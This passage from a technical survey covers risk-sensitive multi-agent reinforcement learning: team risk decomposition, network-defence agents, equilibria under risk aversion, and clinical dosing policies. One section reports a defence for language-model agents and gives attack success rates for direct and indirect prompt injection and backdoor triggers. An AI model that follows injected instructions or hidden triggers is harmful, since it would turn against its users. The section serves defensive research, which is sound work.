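argmin ρ[L(u₁, …, uₙ)] = (argmin ρ[L₁(u₁)], …, argmin ρ[Lₙ(uₙ)])

The left side is the joint action with the lowest risk for the team, and the right side is the combination of actions the agents choose separately. Training produces the distributions L₁ to Lₙ, which need not match the agents' real losses. In the example, training could give agent 2 a distribution that makes the bet look safer than cash.

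An earlier method, *RMIX* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), did not meet this requirement. Each agent learns a distribution of its future reward and chooses the action with the best CVaR. Another network adjusts the agent's risk level by comparing the current distribution with the agent's history. During training, a mixing network combines the agents' CVaRs into one team value, which never falls when an agent's CVaR improves. Qiu and colleagues note that this value is not the team's CVaR. Shen and colleagues show that the method satisfies RIGM only when CVaR covers all outcomes and so equals the ordinary mean.

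RiskQ instead builds the team's distribution from quantiles:

team quantile at level ω = Σ kᵢ × (agent i's quantile at level ω), with every kᵢ ≥ 0

Since VaR is a quantile and CVaR is an average of quantiles, the team's risk is the same weighted sum of the agents' risks. Each agent therefore lowers the team's risk by lowering its own, so RiskQ satisfies RIGM for VaR, CVaR and similar measures.

The proof guarantees that the agents' choices agree with the learned team distribution, but that distribution may be wrong. Suppose agent 1 can also hold cash. When agent 1 does, the fund's CVaR is 0 if agent 2 also holds cash and 10 if agent 2 bets against the market, so agent 2's better option depends on what agent 1 does. With fixed weights, the formula ranks agent 2's options the same way in both cases, so it cannot fit all four results. It may still find the best pair of actions, but its risk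 estimates would be unreliable.

Both methods were developed largely on combat tasks in the computer game StarCraft II, where a defeat does no lasting harm. Eldeeb, Sifaou and colleagues (2024) moved closer to hospital conditions in *Conservative and Risk-Aware Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by training a team entirely from recorded data. They also add up the agents' quantiles, and they penalise high value estimates for actions that the records cover poorly.

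In their simulation, three drones collect readings from 15 sensors. Whenever a drone is inside a risk zone, the team has a 10% chance of a penalty at each step. The table compares the same algorithm with two objectives over 100 test episodes. Returns are in thousands, and values closer to zero are better.

| Objective | Average return | Average return in worst 15% of episodes | Time steps with a drone in the risk zone |
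| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | −1.40 | −2.18 | 8.6% |
| CVaR at 15% | −1.36 | −1.85 | 5.8% |

The cautious team did better on all three measures. Centralised training also needed less data than training each drone separately. When Eldeeb and colleagues trained the drones separately, the CVaR objective lowered their average return. The worst 15% contains only 15 episodes, and a penalty with a 10% chance of occurring is much more common than most catastrophes. Each drone could also observe the whole system, which a trading agent usually cannot do.

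### When CVaR and the catastrophe rate disagree

A team can have a good CVaR and still cause catastrophes often if CVaR is calculated from a different loss than the one used to count catastrophes. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) gives an example in which five agents defend a simulated company network. Over 500 steps, they respond to a scripted attacker by investigating machines, blocking traffic or restoring compromised machines. Restoring a machine takes it offline, so the team has a budget of 50 restores per episode.

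CVaR here is the average return in the worst 10% of episodes, where return measures security. An episode counts as catastrophic if its average alert level exceeds 8, which Silva treats as a sign that the attacker controls many machines. The table gives results for two simple baselines and four learning methods.

| Method | Episodes | Mean return | Worst-10% return | Catastrophic episodes | Episodes over restore budget |
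| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 140 | −6,792 | −8,984 | 0% | 0% |
| Random actions | 140 | −5,149 | −6,737 | 10.7% | 100% |
| Reward only (MAPPO-GAT) | 600 | −3,979 | −5,864 | 3.5% | 100% |
| Extra weight on worst episodes (CVaR-MAPPO) | 100 | −5,131 | −6,509 | 9.0% | 100% |
| Penalties on disruption (C-MAPPO-GAT) | 600 | −6,992 | −9,694 | 0% | 0.3% |
| Penalties, tail weighting and action screening (ACD³-GAT) | 600 | −8,144 | −11,074 | 0.3% | 13.8% |

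The reward-only team had the best worst-10% return, but it had a catastrophe in 3.5% of episodes. The team with penalties on disruption had a much worse tail return and no catastrophes. The same reversal appeared in another 600 episodes per method from longer training runs, with catastrophe rates of 6.3% and 0%. (Seeing none in 600 independent episodes is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5%.)

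This is consistent with the earlier proof that a CVaR limit also limits the probability of a large loss, which applies only when both refer to the same loss. Here, CVaR measures the security return and the catastrophe rate measures alerts. Designers who want CVaR to control a particular catastrophe have to include it in the loss.

A bigger problem is that doing nothing matched or beat the team with penalties on every measure in the table. The penalties clearly reduced disruption compared with the reward-only team, but the experiment doesn't show that the resulting defence was better than none. The alert threshold may also be a poor measure of catastrophe, since the undefended network never crossed it.

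The study is weak evidence against training on CVaR. The method that gave extra weight to the worst episodes was trained only once. The combined method was also meant to emphasise the worst episodes, but its printed formula subtracts the tail term, so the worst of every eight episodes has 10% less influence on the reward part of the update.

The agents can also exceed their shared restore budget. Silva's program blocks further restores once the budget is exhausted, but it updates the count only after all five agents have acted. If one restore is left, all five can restore at the same step and exceed the budget by four. Reserving part of the budget for each agent would prevent this, but some of it might go unused.

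### Workflows of language-model agents

Some AI systems divide a job among specialised agents that work in sequence. For example, one language model might look up literacy rates and another might write the program that plots them. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) considers how to choose among possible chains of agents. Each agent has its own loss, such as a score for the amount of invented information in its output. A chain's loss is the largest of its agents' losses, and the aim is to find the chain whose loss has the lowest VaR.

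The algorithm splits the allowed probability α into shares α₁, …, αₘ for the m agents in a chain. By the union bound, the chance that at least one agent's loss exceeds its own VaR(αᵢ) is at most α, so the largest of these VaRs is an upper bound on the chain's VaR. Giving an agent a bigger share lowers its VaR, so the best split gives more to agents with larger losses.

The program finds that split by dividing α into small equal units and working through the stages in order. For each stage and each amount of budget already used, it keeps only the best partial chain. This avoids checking every chain separately, which can be impractical because the number of chains may grow exponentially with the number of stages.

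Shabadi and Alur tested the algorithm on simulated control tasks with agents trained by reinforcement learning, and used language models only as a motivating example. In every task, the algorithm found the same best chain as an exhaustive search. In a chain of eight agents with α at 10%, the agents' shares of the budget were far from equal, at 16%, 0%, 10%, 23%, 19%, 11%, 7% and 14%.

If the agents' losses are independent, the bound is nearly exact. With unlimited samples and very small units, the reported value for α = 10% is no higher than the best chain's VaR at 9.5%. Correlation makes the bound too cautious. In tests with artificial losses, it was still reasonable at correlations up to 0.5 but failed at 1. With ten identical losses and equal shares, for example, the algorithm would report the VaR at 1% instead of 10%.

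Sampling error is a more serious obstacle for rare events. With 10,000 samples, the estimates were within a couple of percentage points of the intended quantile, which is acceptable for a 10% risk but not for a 0.1% risk. The formal guarantee is much weaker, allowing an error of 26 percentage points for a single chain of eight agents with 100 units and 95% confidence. Reducing this error to 0.1 points would take about 700 million samples.

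Using the largest loss also means that repeated small losses don't add up. A chain that leaks a little private information at all ten steps has the same loss as one that does so once. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, instead set one budget for the total cost of a workflow. They apply it to the steps of a single language-model agent, which may search for information, make plans and use other software:

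1. After each step, rules and a language model score its safety cost. The program subtracts the cost from the remaining budget.
2. Before the next step, the program samples several possible outputs of the proposed action and averages the highest costs, giving the worst ones the most weight.
3. If this tail cost is within the remaining budget, the agent may take the step. If it uses up the budget exactly, the workflow then stops.
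4. If the tail cost is too high, the program rejects the action and tries another. After several rejections, it ends the workflow with a safe standard response.

The method was tested against attacks on agents built from four language models. In direct prompt injection, the attacker adds harmful instructions to the user's request. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts them in material that the agent retrieves. A backdoor attack uses a hidden trigger to make the agent follow a harmful plan. The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded.

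| Attack | No defence | Best other defence tested | Shared tail budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct prompt injection | 76.9% | 63.9% | 45.2% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 48.6% | 46.0% | 29.7% |
| Backdoor | 85.2% | 63.6% | 35.2% |

Without an attack, the agents completed 63.6% of tasks with the method and 61.8% with no defence, so the method did not make them less useful. Both the budget and the tail measure seem to matter. Under direct prompt injection, the average success rate of attacks rose to 85.5% without the shared budget and to 78.9% when the program used average costs instead of tail costs. On another benchmark, AgentDojo, the method reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 47.5% to 3.9%.

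These are large improvements, but a defence that fails against 30% to 45% of attacks does not make catastrophes rare. The budget also doesn't limit the chance that a whole workflow exceeds it. If the program averages the worst 5% of costs, a step that just passes the check can have a 5% chance of going over the remaining budget. Ten such steps would have a combined chance of about 40%. Because Pan and colleagues subtract only the costs that occur, an agent that takes a dangerous step and gets lucky has the same budget left as one that took no risk.

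### One faulty teammate

A single faulty agent can make an otherwise safe team dangerous, but the added risk is limited by how often the fault changes that agent's actions. Suppose the fault changes the agent's action with probability at most ε at each of T steps. If the healthy and faulty teams run with the same random events, their episodes are identical until the first changed action. By the union bound, the chance of any changed action is at most Tε, so the fault raises the team's probability of catastrophe by at most Tε.

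If the fault changes one action in 10,000 and an episode has 250 steps, the increase is at most 2.5 percentage points. If it changes every action, the bound is above 100% and guarantees nothing. Safety then depends on how the other agents respond or on a filter that blocks dangerous actions.

Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, derive a related bound on how much errors in agents' observations can add to the team's safety cost. The bound is proportional to the size of the errors and to the square of the number of affected agents, so it is four times as high for two affected agents as for one. They also prove that, when the team is at its safety limit and the unaffected agents can influence the cost, some response by those agents would cancel a small increase in that cost. The proof does not guarantee that the trained agents will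 choose that response.

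## Agents with separate interests

A team with one shared outcome has a single measure of risk to control. Competing banks, funds and insurers each have their own gains and losses, and each one's risk depends partly on policies that others choose.

### Risk that comes from other agents

Suppose a fund's program has ten days to sell a large block of shares. News may move the price. A rival program may sell on the same day because it randomises its orders to stay unpredictable. The fund also may not know whether the rival is a patient investor or a firm that urgently needs cash.

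In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) distinguish environment risk, such as the news, from policy risk, which comes from the other agents' random choices. They treat the environment as fixed, whereas policy risk changes as the other agents learn.

Game theorists model unknown aims as a Bayesian game, in which each agent has a private type, such as "patient" or "short of cash", and the others know only its probability. Uncertainty about types can make extreme outcomes much more likely than policy risk does, even when the average is the same. If the rival has an independent 10% chance of selling each day, the fund expects one bad day over ten days, and the chance that all ten are bad is one in ten billion. If there is a 10% chance that the rival must sell every day, the fund still expects one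 bad day, but the chance that all ten are bad is 10%. Most results below assume that the agents know one another's aims.

### A game in which caution changes the outcome

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can raise its average payoff by changing its own policy alone. A risk-averse equilibrium replaces the average with a risk-adjusted score:

scoreᵢ(πᵢ\*, π₋ᵢ\*) ≥ scoreᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ\*) for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ

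Here πᵢ is agent i's policy, π₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' policies, and the stars mark the equilibrium. The score could be the average payoff in the worst 10% of cases.

In this example, two banks have each lent money to the same firm, and each must decide whether to renew its loan. The firm needs both loans to survive. A bank that withdraws gets its money back and earns 6 elsewhere. In each cell, bank 1's payoff comes first.

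| | Bank 2 renews | Bank 2 withdraws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bank 1 renews | 10, 10 | −20, 6 |
| Bank 1 withdraws | 6, −20 | 6, 6 |

Without mistakes, both renewing and both withdrawing are Nash equilibria. Now suppose each bank does the opposite of what it intends 5% of the time. If bank 2 intends to renew, bank 1 can expect these results from its own two options:

| Bank 1's action | Average payoff | Average in worst 10% of cases |
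| --- | --- | --- |
| Renew | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5 | (5% × −20 + 5% × 10)/10% = −5 |
| Withdraw | 6 | 6 |

Two banks that each maximise their average outcome can keep renewing. If they instead maximise the average of their worst 10% of outcomes, both withdraw, and neither gains by renewing alone, because renewing while the other bank withdraws scores −20. Both banks then average 6 instead of the 8.5 they would average if both renewed. A bank that maximises its average outcome renews if the other's chance of withdrawing is below 13.3%, but the cautious bank renews only if that chance is below 1.3%.

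*A Game-Theoretic Framework for Managing Risk in Multi-Agent Systems* (Slumbers, Mguni and colleagues, 2022) uses a different score, the mean payoff minus γ times the payoff's variance, and gives every action a small minimum probability to represent mistakes. If that minimum is 5%, it is no longer an equilibrium for both banks to renew once γ exceeds about 0.031. Variance penalises unexpected gains as well as losses, a known drawback that the researchers acknowledge. With γ above 0.2, an agent would prefer 10 for certain to an equal chance of 10 or 20.

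Their experiments include a driving simulation in which cars can overtake slow vehicles on a two-way road and crash if they meet in the middle. Agents trained towards the risk-averse equilibrium crashed in 5.5 of 50 episodes on average, against 38.5 to 43 for five other training methods. They also had the highest average reward. (Their crashes and arrivals add up to 51.5, so the counts may be slightly off.)

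A second simulation resembles the lending game. Two agents can gather plants safely or hunt a stag together for a high reward, but the stag injures an agent that hunts it alone. The risk-averse agents gathered plants and the others hunted. When the risk-averse agents played with each other, however, the stag injured them 5.7 times on average, within the range of 2.8 to 6.8 for the other methods. Their caution helped them when Slumbers and colleagues paired them with agents trained towards a Nash equilibrium, which kept hunting alone and getting hurt.

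### When such an equilibrium exists

Slumbers and colleagues prove that their equilibrium exists in every game with finitely many agents and actions. In *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024) prove the same for a broad class of convex risk measures, including entropic risk. In both papers, agents are averse to other agents' randomness but not to their own.

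An equilibrium may require agents to randomise between actions. The standard proof that an equilibrium exists requires that, when an agent has two equally good actions, every mixture of them is at least as good. An agent averse to the risk from its own randomising may rate a mixture below either action, because switching between a risky action with a high mean payoff and a safe one with a lower mean adds variance. Mazumdar and colleagues cite earlier work by Fiat and Papadimitriou showing that an equilibrium may then not exist, and that deciding whether one does can be NP-complete.

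The condition is less appealing when the outcome is a catastrophe. A fatal dose harms a patient just as much if the program chose it using its own random number generator. Suppose a policy chooses a dose worth −1,000 with probability 1% and a dose worth 20 otherwise. Under a score that first averages over the agent's own randomness, this policy has a certain value of 9.8 and no risk. The designers would have to remove the dangerous dose from the agent's options or limit its probability separately.

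### When agents can find one

An equilibrium is useful only if the agents can find it. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even with two players, so computer scientists do not expect any method to be fast for every game. Agents can quickly learn a looser solution called a coarse correlated equilibrium, but it may require them to coordinate their random choices and may include actions that are never sensible.

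Mazumdar and colleagues show that risk aversion makes the problem tractable if the agents are also imperfect optimisers, which choose better actions more often but never rule any action out. The method has four steps:

1. Give each agent an imaginary adversary that can change the probabilities of the other agents' actions, at a cost that grows with the size of the change. The agent's loss against this adversary, net of that cost, equals its risk-adjusted loss.
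2. Add a term to each agent's objective that rewards randomness, with strength ε.
3. Let the agents and adversaries play repeatedly. Each adjusts its policy so that, over time, no fixed alternative would have done noticeably better on average.
4. Average each agent's policy over the rounds.

The averages form a risk-averse equilibrium if the agents are random enough for their level of risk aversion. For two agents with entropic risk and one particular randomness term, the log barrier, the condition is

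β₁β₂ε₁ε₂ ≥ 1

where β is the coefficient of entropic risk. The payoffs do not appear in the condition, so designers can check it without knowing the game.

The condition can require agents to act very randomly. Suppose one of an agent's two actions always leads to a loss 100 larger than the other. With β and ε both equal to 1 for both agents, the agent still picks the worse action about 1% of the time. With β = 0.01, a more natural value for losses of this size, ε must be 100, and the agent picks the worse action 38% of the time. These figures fall to practically zero and 27% in a second version of the result, which uses a related risk measure and logit responses, in which an action's probability falls exponentially with its loss. The condition guarantees tractability but may not be necessary for it, so the problem might also be tractable with less random agents. With more than two agents,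 each agent's ε must be at least a sum with one term for every other agent, which suggests that markets with many agents require more randomness.

This guarantee does not cover CVaR. The penalty on CVaR's imaginary adversary is zero for changes up to a limit and infinite beyond it, and the proof requires a penalty without such a jump.

Mazumdar and colleagues argue that the condition is realistic because parameters satisfying it can reproduce people's average choices in 13 laboratory games to within 1%. This test is weak because the model has four adjustable parameters and each game supplies only two averages to match.

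For games with many steps, the algorithm works backwards from the last step and finds an equilibrium in each state. It applies the risk measures again at every step, so it can be too pessimistic, like iterated CVaR. It also needs samples of every joint action in every state, which is impractical for large groups of agents. In a small simulated world with a cliff, one agent was so careful to avoid the other's path that it never reached its goal.

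Gonzales and colleagues extend the approach to environments with too many states to list. Their algorithm approximates values as weighted sums of d features. They measure its regret, the total shortfall against agents' best responses during learning, and prove that over K episodes of H steps it is at most about

L × B × √(K d³ H³) + K × H × (approximation errors)

where B is the range of possible values and L measures how sensitive the risk measure is to errors. The number of states does not appear. Per episode, the first part shrinks with experience, by a factor of ten for every hundredfold increase in episodes. The second part never shrinks, so errors in estimating risk or solving for the equilibrium set a floor.

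They also prove that their equilibrium changes gradually as the payoff estimates change, whereas a Nash equilibrium can change abruptly. In the lending game, a bank that uses the worst-10% average and always picks its best action switches suddenly from renewing to withdrawing when its estimate of the other bank's error rate passes 1.3%. The added randomness smooths such jumps. In tests on coordination tasks, the resulting agents coped better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained towards a Nash equilibrium.

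### Whose regret counts

When agents differ in risk aversion, the way designers combine their regrets into one figure can affect which agents the resulting policies favour. In *Taming Equilibrium Bias in Risk-Sensitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Fei and Xu (2024) study agents with entropic risk and find that the usual measure of regret can lead to policies that favour the most risk-sensitive agents and neglect the rest. They call this problem equilibrium bias.

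The cause is that the agents' regrets can differ in scale. Under entropic risk, strong risk aversion can magnify estimation errors exponentially. Suppose that, after the same amount of training, a regret of 1,000 is normal for a very cautious agent and 10 is normal for a less cautious one. An algorithm that only has to keep the larger regret to at most 1,000 can leave the less cautious agent with 100 times its normal regret.

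Fei and Xu's corrected measure, risk-balanced regret, adjusts each agent's regret for its own risk sensitivity before combining them. A regret of 1,000 then counts as 1 for the cautious agent and 100 for the bolder one, which makes the neglect visible. Fei and Xu give a learning algorithm with near-optimal guarantees under this measure. The correction makes the treatment of agents more even, but it does not limit any agent's probability of catastrophe.

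### Games estimated from a few observations

Agents often know the payoffs only from a few past cases. Penalising risk helps a single decision-maker avoid choices that looked good in a small sample by luck. *Data-Driven Games with Coherent Risk Measures* (Gangwani and Sinha, 2026) examines whether it still helps when several players penalise risk at once.

In one model, each player averages its payoff over everyone's mix of actions in each sampled case, then applies a coherent risk measure across the cases, so the risk comes from the environment. An equilibrium always exists with finitely many actions and samples. For CVaR and two other measures, finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete, so risk aversion without added randomness does not make the problem easy.

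Gangwani and Sinha's main test of performance on new data is a variant of the prisoner's dilemma. In half the cases, a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, as in the usual dilemma. In a quarter, players benefit only from mutual cooperation, and in the remaining quarter, only from mutual defection. Players see five cases and maximise their mean payoff minus a penalty on the average shortfall below the mean. They repeated this 100 times and tested the resulting strategies on 10,000 new cases.

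A higher penalty raised the average payoff on new cases, though unevenly, and the worst-case payoff fell. The researchers attribute the unevenness to the game's several equilibria, which shift as the penalty changes.

Much of the gain seems to come from cooperation rather than better statistics. With the true probabilities and no penalty, both players defect and receive an average payoff of 0.75. Once the penalty weight exceeds about 0.5, a second equilibrium appears in which each player cooperates 78% of the time and averages 1.84, because cooperating protects against cases where defection yields nothing. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, so the result depends on which equilibrium the players reach. A single investor does not face this problem, because the market in the investor's model does not respond to the penalty.

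Caution can also make results worse. In another of their games, two players each earn 1 if they choose the same action in the first state or different actions in the second, and 0 otherwise. The first state has a probability of 60%. With a penalty weight of 0.2, always choosing the same action is an equilibrium and earns each player 1 in 60% of cases. With a weight of 0.8, it is no longer an equilibrium, and in those that remain, at least one player chooses by tossing a fair coin. The model's payoff is then a steady 0.5 in both states, because it is averaged over the coin toss before risk is measured. In each actual round, however, the chance of earning nothing has risen from 40% to 50%.

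### The case for optimism

*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that, when agents have identical rewards, risk-seeking might get them out of the worse equilibria that caution can push them into. While such agents are still learning, their partners often act unpredictably. An action that earns a high reward only if the partner cooperates therefore looks bad on average, so learners settle for a safer one.

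Their remedy reverses the sign in entropic risk. An agent values a state at (1/β) × ln E[exp(βQ)], where Q is the future reward from the agents' joint action, so the best joint actions get extra weight. They tested it in a small grid where the best meeting point carries a penalty of 10 if one agent strays. Ordinary learners mostly ended up at a safer but less rewarding point, while optimistic learners found the best one.

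In a harder task, where two agents balance a ball on a table, the best optimistic version scored 169.2 and ordinary learning scored 167.1, averaged over ten training runs. The difference of about 1% could be due to chance, since the ordinary method's scores had a standard deviation of 4.1.

Optimism is dangerous outside a simulator. In the lending game, a bank that uses this formula with β = 0.1 renews even if the other bank has only a 66% chance of renewing. Renewing then pays about −0.2 on average, while withdrawing pays 6. But optimism may be needed only during training. For a policy that does not randomise, the optimistic value equals the ordinary one, so the formula affects which policy the agents find but not how good it appears afterwards. Designers could train optimistic agents in a simulator, where mistakes do no harm, and then use a cautious measure to decide whether to deploy them.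 This works best when the agents share a goal. Zhang and colleagues' results do not cover rivals, which might exploit an optimistic agent.

### Protection for each agent and danger for the group

In the lending game, the firm fails unless both banks renew. If the banks' mistakes are independent, the firm's chance of failure is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% when both intend to renew and 1 − 0.05² = 99.75% when both intend to withdraw. Each cautious bank protects itself by its own measure when it withdraws, but together they make the firm's failure almost certain. Neither bank's score includes the losses to the firm's employees and other creditors.

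Caution does not always have this effect. It reduced crashes among the simulated drivers and systemic defaults in the interbank model described earlier. The direction of the effect depends on whether the action that protects one agent also protects the others, which the definition of a risk-averse equilibrium does not require.

The definition also sets no maximum for any agent's risk. It requires only that no agent can improve its own score by acting alone, which can be true even when every available option is dangerous. The cautious drivers still crashed in 11% of episodes. Bounding the group's risk requires a separate constraint on all the policies together or a change to the payoffs.

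For example, a government could compensate a bank that renews alone. With a payment above 22, both cautious banks renewing would again be an equilibrium, but so would both withdrawing. Only a payment above 26 would make renewing the better choice whatever the other bank does. The firm's chance of failure would then return to 9.75%, and the government would bear the tail risk that the banks had refused.

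## Treatment policies in healthcare

Most learned treatment policies involve a single agent trained on past records or in a simulator. Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare*, reviewed 46 studies published from 2014 to 2024, concentrated in endocrinology, critical care, oncology and behavioural health. They describe defining the reward as a significant challenge, because patients care about more than survival and a treatment that helps now can do harm later.

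### From a patient's chart to a learning problem

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a common test case. A patient's blood pressure can fall so low that organs fail. Doctors respond with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Too little of either can leave the organs without enough blood, but too much fluid can fill the lungs and too much vasopressor can cut off circulation.

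Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, turn this into a learning problem using 7,501 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital:

- The state consists of 46 features, such as vital signs and laboratory values.
- Each time step lasts one hour. The records run from 24 hours before diagnosis to 48 hours after it.
- The action is one of five fluid levels combined with one of five vasopressor levels, which gives 25 choices.
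- In the simplest version, the agent receives 100 if the patient leaves intensive care alive and −100 if the patient dies there.

After three hours there are 25³ = 15,625 possible dose sequences, more than twice the number of patients. The agent therefore has to evaluate most sequences using data from patients who received similar ones.

If the probability of death is p, the expected reward is 100 − 200p, so an ordinary agent that maximises expected reward also minimises the probability of death, without CVaR or any other risk measure. As before, this holds exactly only when there is no discounting, because discounting rewards the agent for delaying a death.

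A single reward after 72 decisions gives the agent little to learn from. Many researchers therefore add hourly rewards for improvements in the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure, or in particular vital signs. Xu and colleagues warn that a bonus for keeping blood pressure in a target range may lead the agent to raise it regardless of harm to the patient. Their own reward is the change in an overall health score minus a penalty for treatment. Older measurements count for less, because a normal heart rate from 12 hours ago is poor evidence of present health.

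A language model writes candidate reward formulas, and a program compares them partly by how closely the total reward tracks survival and stable organ function in the records. A formula could score well on this comparison because it reflects how ill the patients were at the start rather than how well their doctors treated them.

### Which deaths count

Xu and colleagues' simplest reward counts only deaths in intensive care. They argue that an agent penalised for a death 60 days after discharge may wrongly learn that stabilising and discharging a patient is a mistake. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) take the opposite view in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* and count deaths up to 30 days after discharge.

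They used 47,144 intensive-care stays to train policies that set hourly doses of opioids, propofol, benzodiazepines and dexmedetomidine. For a stay of T hours, the reward in each hour is

reward = −w × (pain score / maximum score) / T − m × (1 in the last hour if the patient died, otherwise 0)

One policy had m = 0, so it learned only to reduce pain. The other had m = 10w, so it also learned to avoid death. Both also had an incentive to stay close to the doses clinicians had given.

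Romero-Hernández and Camara then measured how closely each policy agreed with clinicians' doses in the 20% of stays held out for testing. Closer agreement was correlated with less pain for both policies. It was also correlated with higher mortality for the pain-only policy (0.119), but with lower mortality for the policy that penalised death (−0.316). The policies differed most for patients with several other illnesses, for whom the pain-only policy recommended more opioids and less propofol.

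These correlations don't show that either policy would change anyone's chance of survival. Suppose a ward has 500 robust patients, 4% of whom die whatever drugs they receive, and 500 frail patients, 20% of whom die whatever drugs they receive. If a policy closely matches the doctors' doses for 80% of the robust patients but only 20% of the frail ones, mortality is 7.2% among patients whose doses match closely and 16.8% among the rest, even though the doses made no difference.

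The study's results fit this explanation. Agreement with the policy that penalised death fell as patients' other illnesses increased, while the pain-only policy tended to reinforce the doses typical of sicker patients. Romero-Hernández and Camara say that their results are associations and do not establish causation.

The comparison also does not resolve the disagreement about later deaths, because neither policy penalised only deaths in intensive care. Even the safer policy penalises death fairly lightly. With m = 10w, and ignoring discounting, lowering average pain by a tenth of the scale offsets one extra death per 100 patients. Few doctors would accept that trade-off, and a hospital that set these weights would need to defend them.

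### Dead-ends

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines a dead-end as a state from which the patient will die regardless of all future treatment. In the earlier Bellman equation for the smallest probability of death, a dead-end has V(s) = 1. The opposite is a rescue state, from which recovery is reachable with certainty. Fatemi and colleagues point out that records show when a patient died or recovered, but not when the patient entered a dead-end or rescue state, which may have been much earlier.

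Their rule, called treatment security, limits how often a policy may choose a dangerous treatment:

π(a | s) ≤ 1 − P(treatment a leads to a dead-end)

If a treatment has an 80% chance of leading to a dead-end, a secure policy can choose it with a probability of at most 20%. Fatemi and colleagues trained one neural network to build patient states from records and two more to discover and confirm dead-ends. They report that dead-ends exist in real data from septic patients, and that the treatments given sometimes differed from the secure ones. This finding depends on the networks' estimates, because the records contain only the outcomes of treatments that were given.

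The cap works best against very dangerous treatments and hardly restricts moderately dangerous ones. If a treatment has a 1% chance of leading to a dead-end, the policy can still choose it 99% of the time. Over 72 hourly decisions, a policy that did this and otherwise chose a safe alternative would put 51% of patients in a dead-end. The rule can also be impossible to satisfy. If the only two options each have an 80% chance of leading to a dead-end, the policy can choose each at most 20% of the time, which leaves no permitted option for the other 60%.

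*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) estimates the distribution of outcomes and uses the expected worst-case outcome (conditional value at risk, or CVaR) instead of the average to give earlier warnings. If death is the only outcome that counts, this has much the same effect as lowering the alarm threshold. CVaR at 10% is then ten times the probability of death, up to a maximum of 1, so an alarm set at 0.5 goes off when the estimated probability of death reaches 5%. This gives doctors more time to act but also causes more false alarms.

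### Insulin after heart surgery

Dead-end methods identify treatments to avoid. Later studies have tried to learn complete dosing policies that take risk into account. In *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained GLUCOSE, a program that recommends hourly insulin doses on the first day after surgery. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, and about 7% of patients in their data had at least one reading below 70 mg/dL.

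The reward is 0.2 for each hour at 140–180 mg/dL, falls to −1 at 70 and 220, and remains −1 beyond those limits. Large doses carry a small extra penalty. GLUCOSE learns a distribution of future rewards, and a conservative training method lowers its estimates for doses that are rare in the records. Desman and colleagues compared GLUCOSE's estimated total reward with that of the treating clinicians, on a scale from roughly −3 to 0.6.

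| Patients | Number | Clinicians | GLUCOSE (estimated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same hospital | 920 | −1.29 | 0.00 |
| Other hospitals | 649 | −1.02 | −0.63 |

Desman and colleagues trained 200 models and chose the one that did best on the 920 patients in the first row, so the result from other hospitals is more reliable. The model's advantage over clinicians fell from 1.29 at the original hospital to 0.39 at the others.

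Two senior endocrinologists recommended doses for 20 patients. GLUCOSE's doses differed from theirs by an average of 0.90 units an hour for the ten patients from the original hospital, compared with 1.97 for the doses the patients were given. For the ten from other hospitals, the figures were 1.90 and 2.24. The endocrinologists saw each patient's whole record, including later glucose levels, while GLUCOSE used only the data available at the time. Two other specialists, who did not know which doses came from the program, rated its doses as comparable to or better than the human recommendations in safety, effectiveness and acceptability.

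This is good evidence that GLUCOSE gives sensible doses in ordinary cases, but weak evidence about catastrophes. A glucose level of 30, which can cause seizures or coma, receives the same reward as 69. Desman and colleagues excluded patients who died within 24 hours of entering intensive care, so the program never learned from those deaths. They also do not describe an objective that gives the worst outcomes extra weight. A learned distribution makes such an objective possible, but an agent that averages over the distribution still maximises the mean.

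### HIV treatment in a simulator

Moghimi and Ku gave extra weight to the worst outcomes in a simulator of HIV treatment. The state consists of six measurements of cells and virus in the blood. Every 20 days, for 1,000 days, the agent chooses doses of two drugs whose effectiveness varies at random. The objective gives 40% of the weight to the mean reward and 60% to the average reward in the worst 10% of episodes.

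The table compares four learning methods with and without this objective. A score of 0 corresponds to random treatment and 100 to an expert policy. The first two methods learned by interacting with the simulator, and the other two from stored simulated treatments. DSAC applies the risk measure again at every step, while the other three apply it to the whole episode.

| Method | Mean objective: average | Mean objective: worst 10% | Risk-averse objective: average | Risk-averse objective: worst 10% |
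| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AC | 48.1 | 10.8 | 55.0 | 16.2 |
| DSAC | 81.2 | 27.7 | 87.9 | 30.8 |
| AWAC | 46.7 | 3.5 | 52.8 | 10.3 |
| TD3BC | 71.8 | 37.3 | 76.0 | 43.7 |

The risk-averse objective improved the worst outcomes in every row. It also improved the average, even though the ordinary versions were trained to maximise it, probably because they had not found the best policy. For AC and DSAC, the differences are small compared with the variation across the five training runs. The improvements are clearer for the methods that learned from stored data, which is closer to the situation in a hospital. But the score combines many aspects of simulated health and doesn't translate into a probability of death.

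### Staying close to familiar treatment

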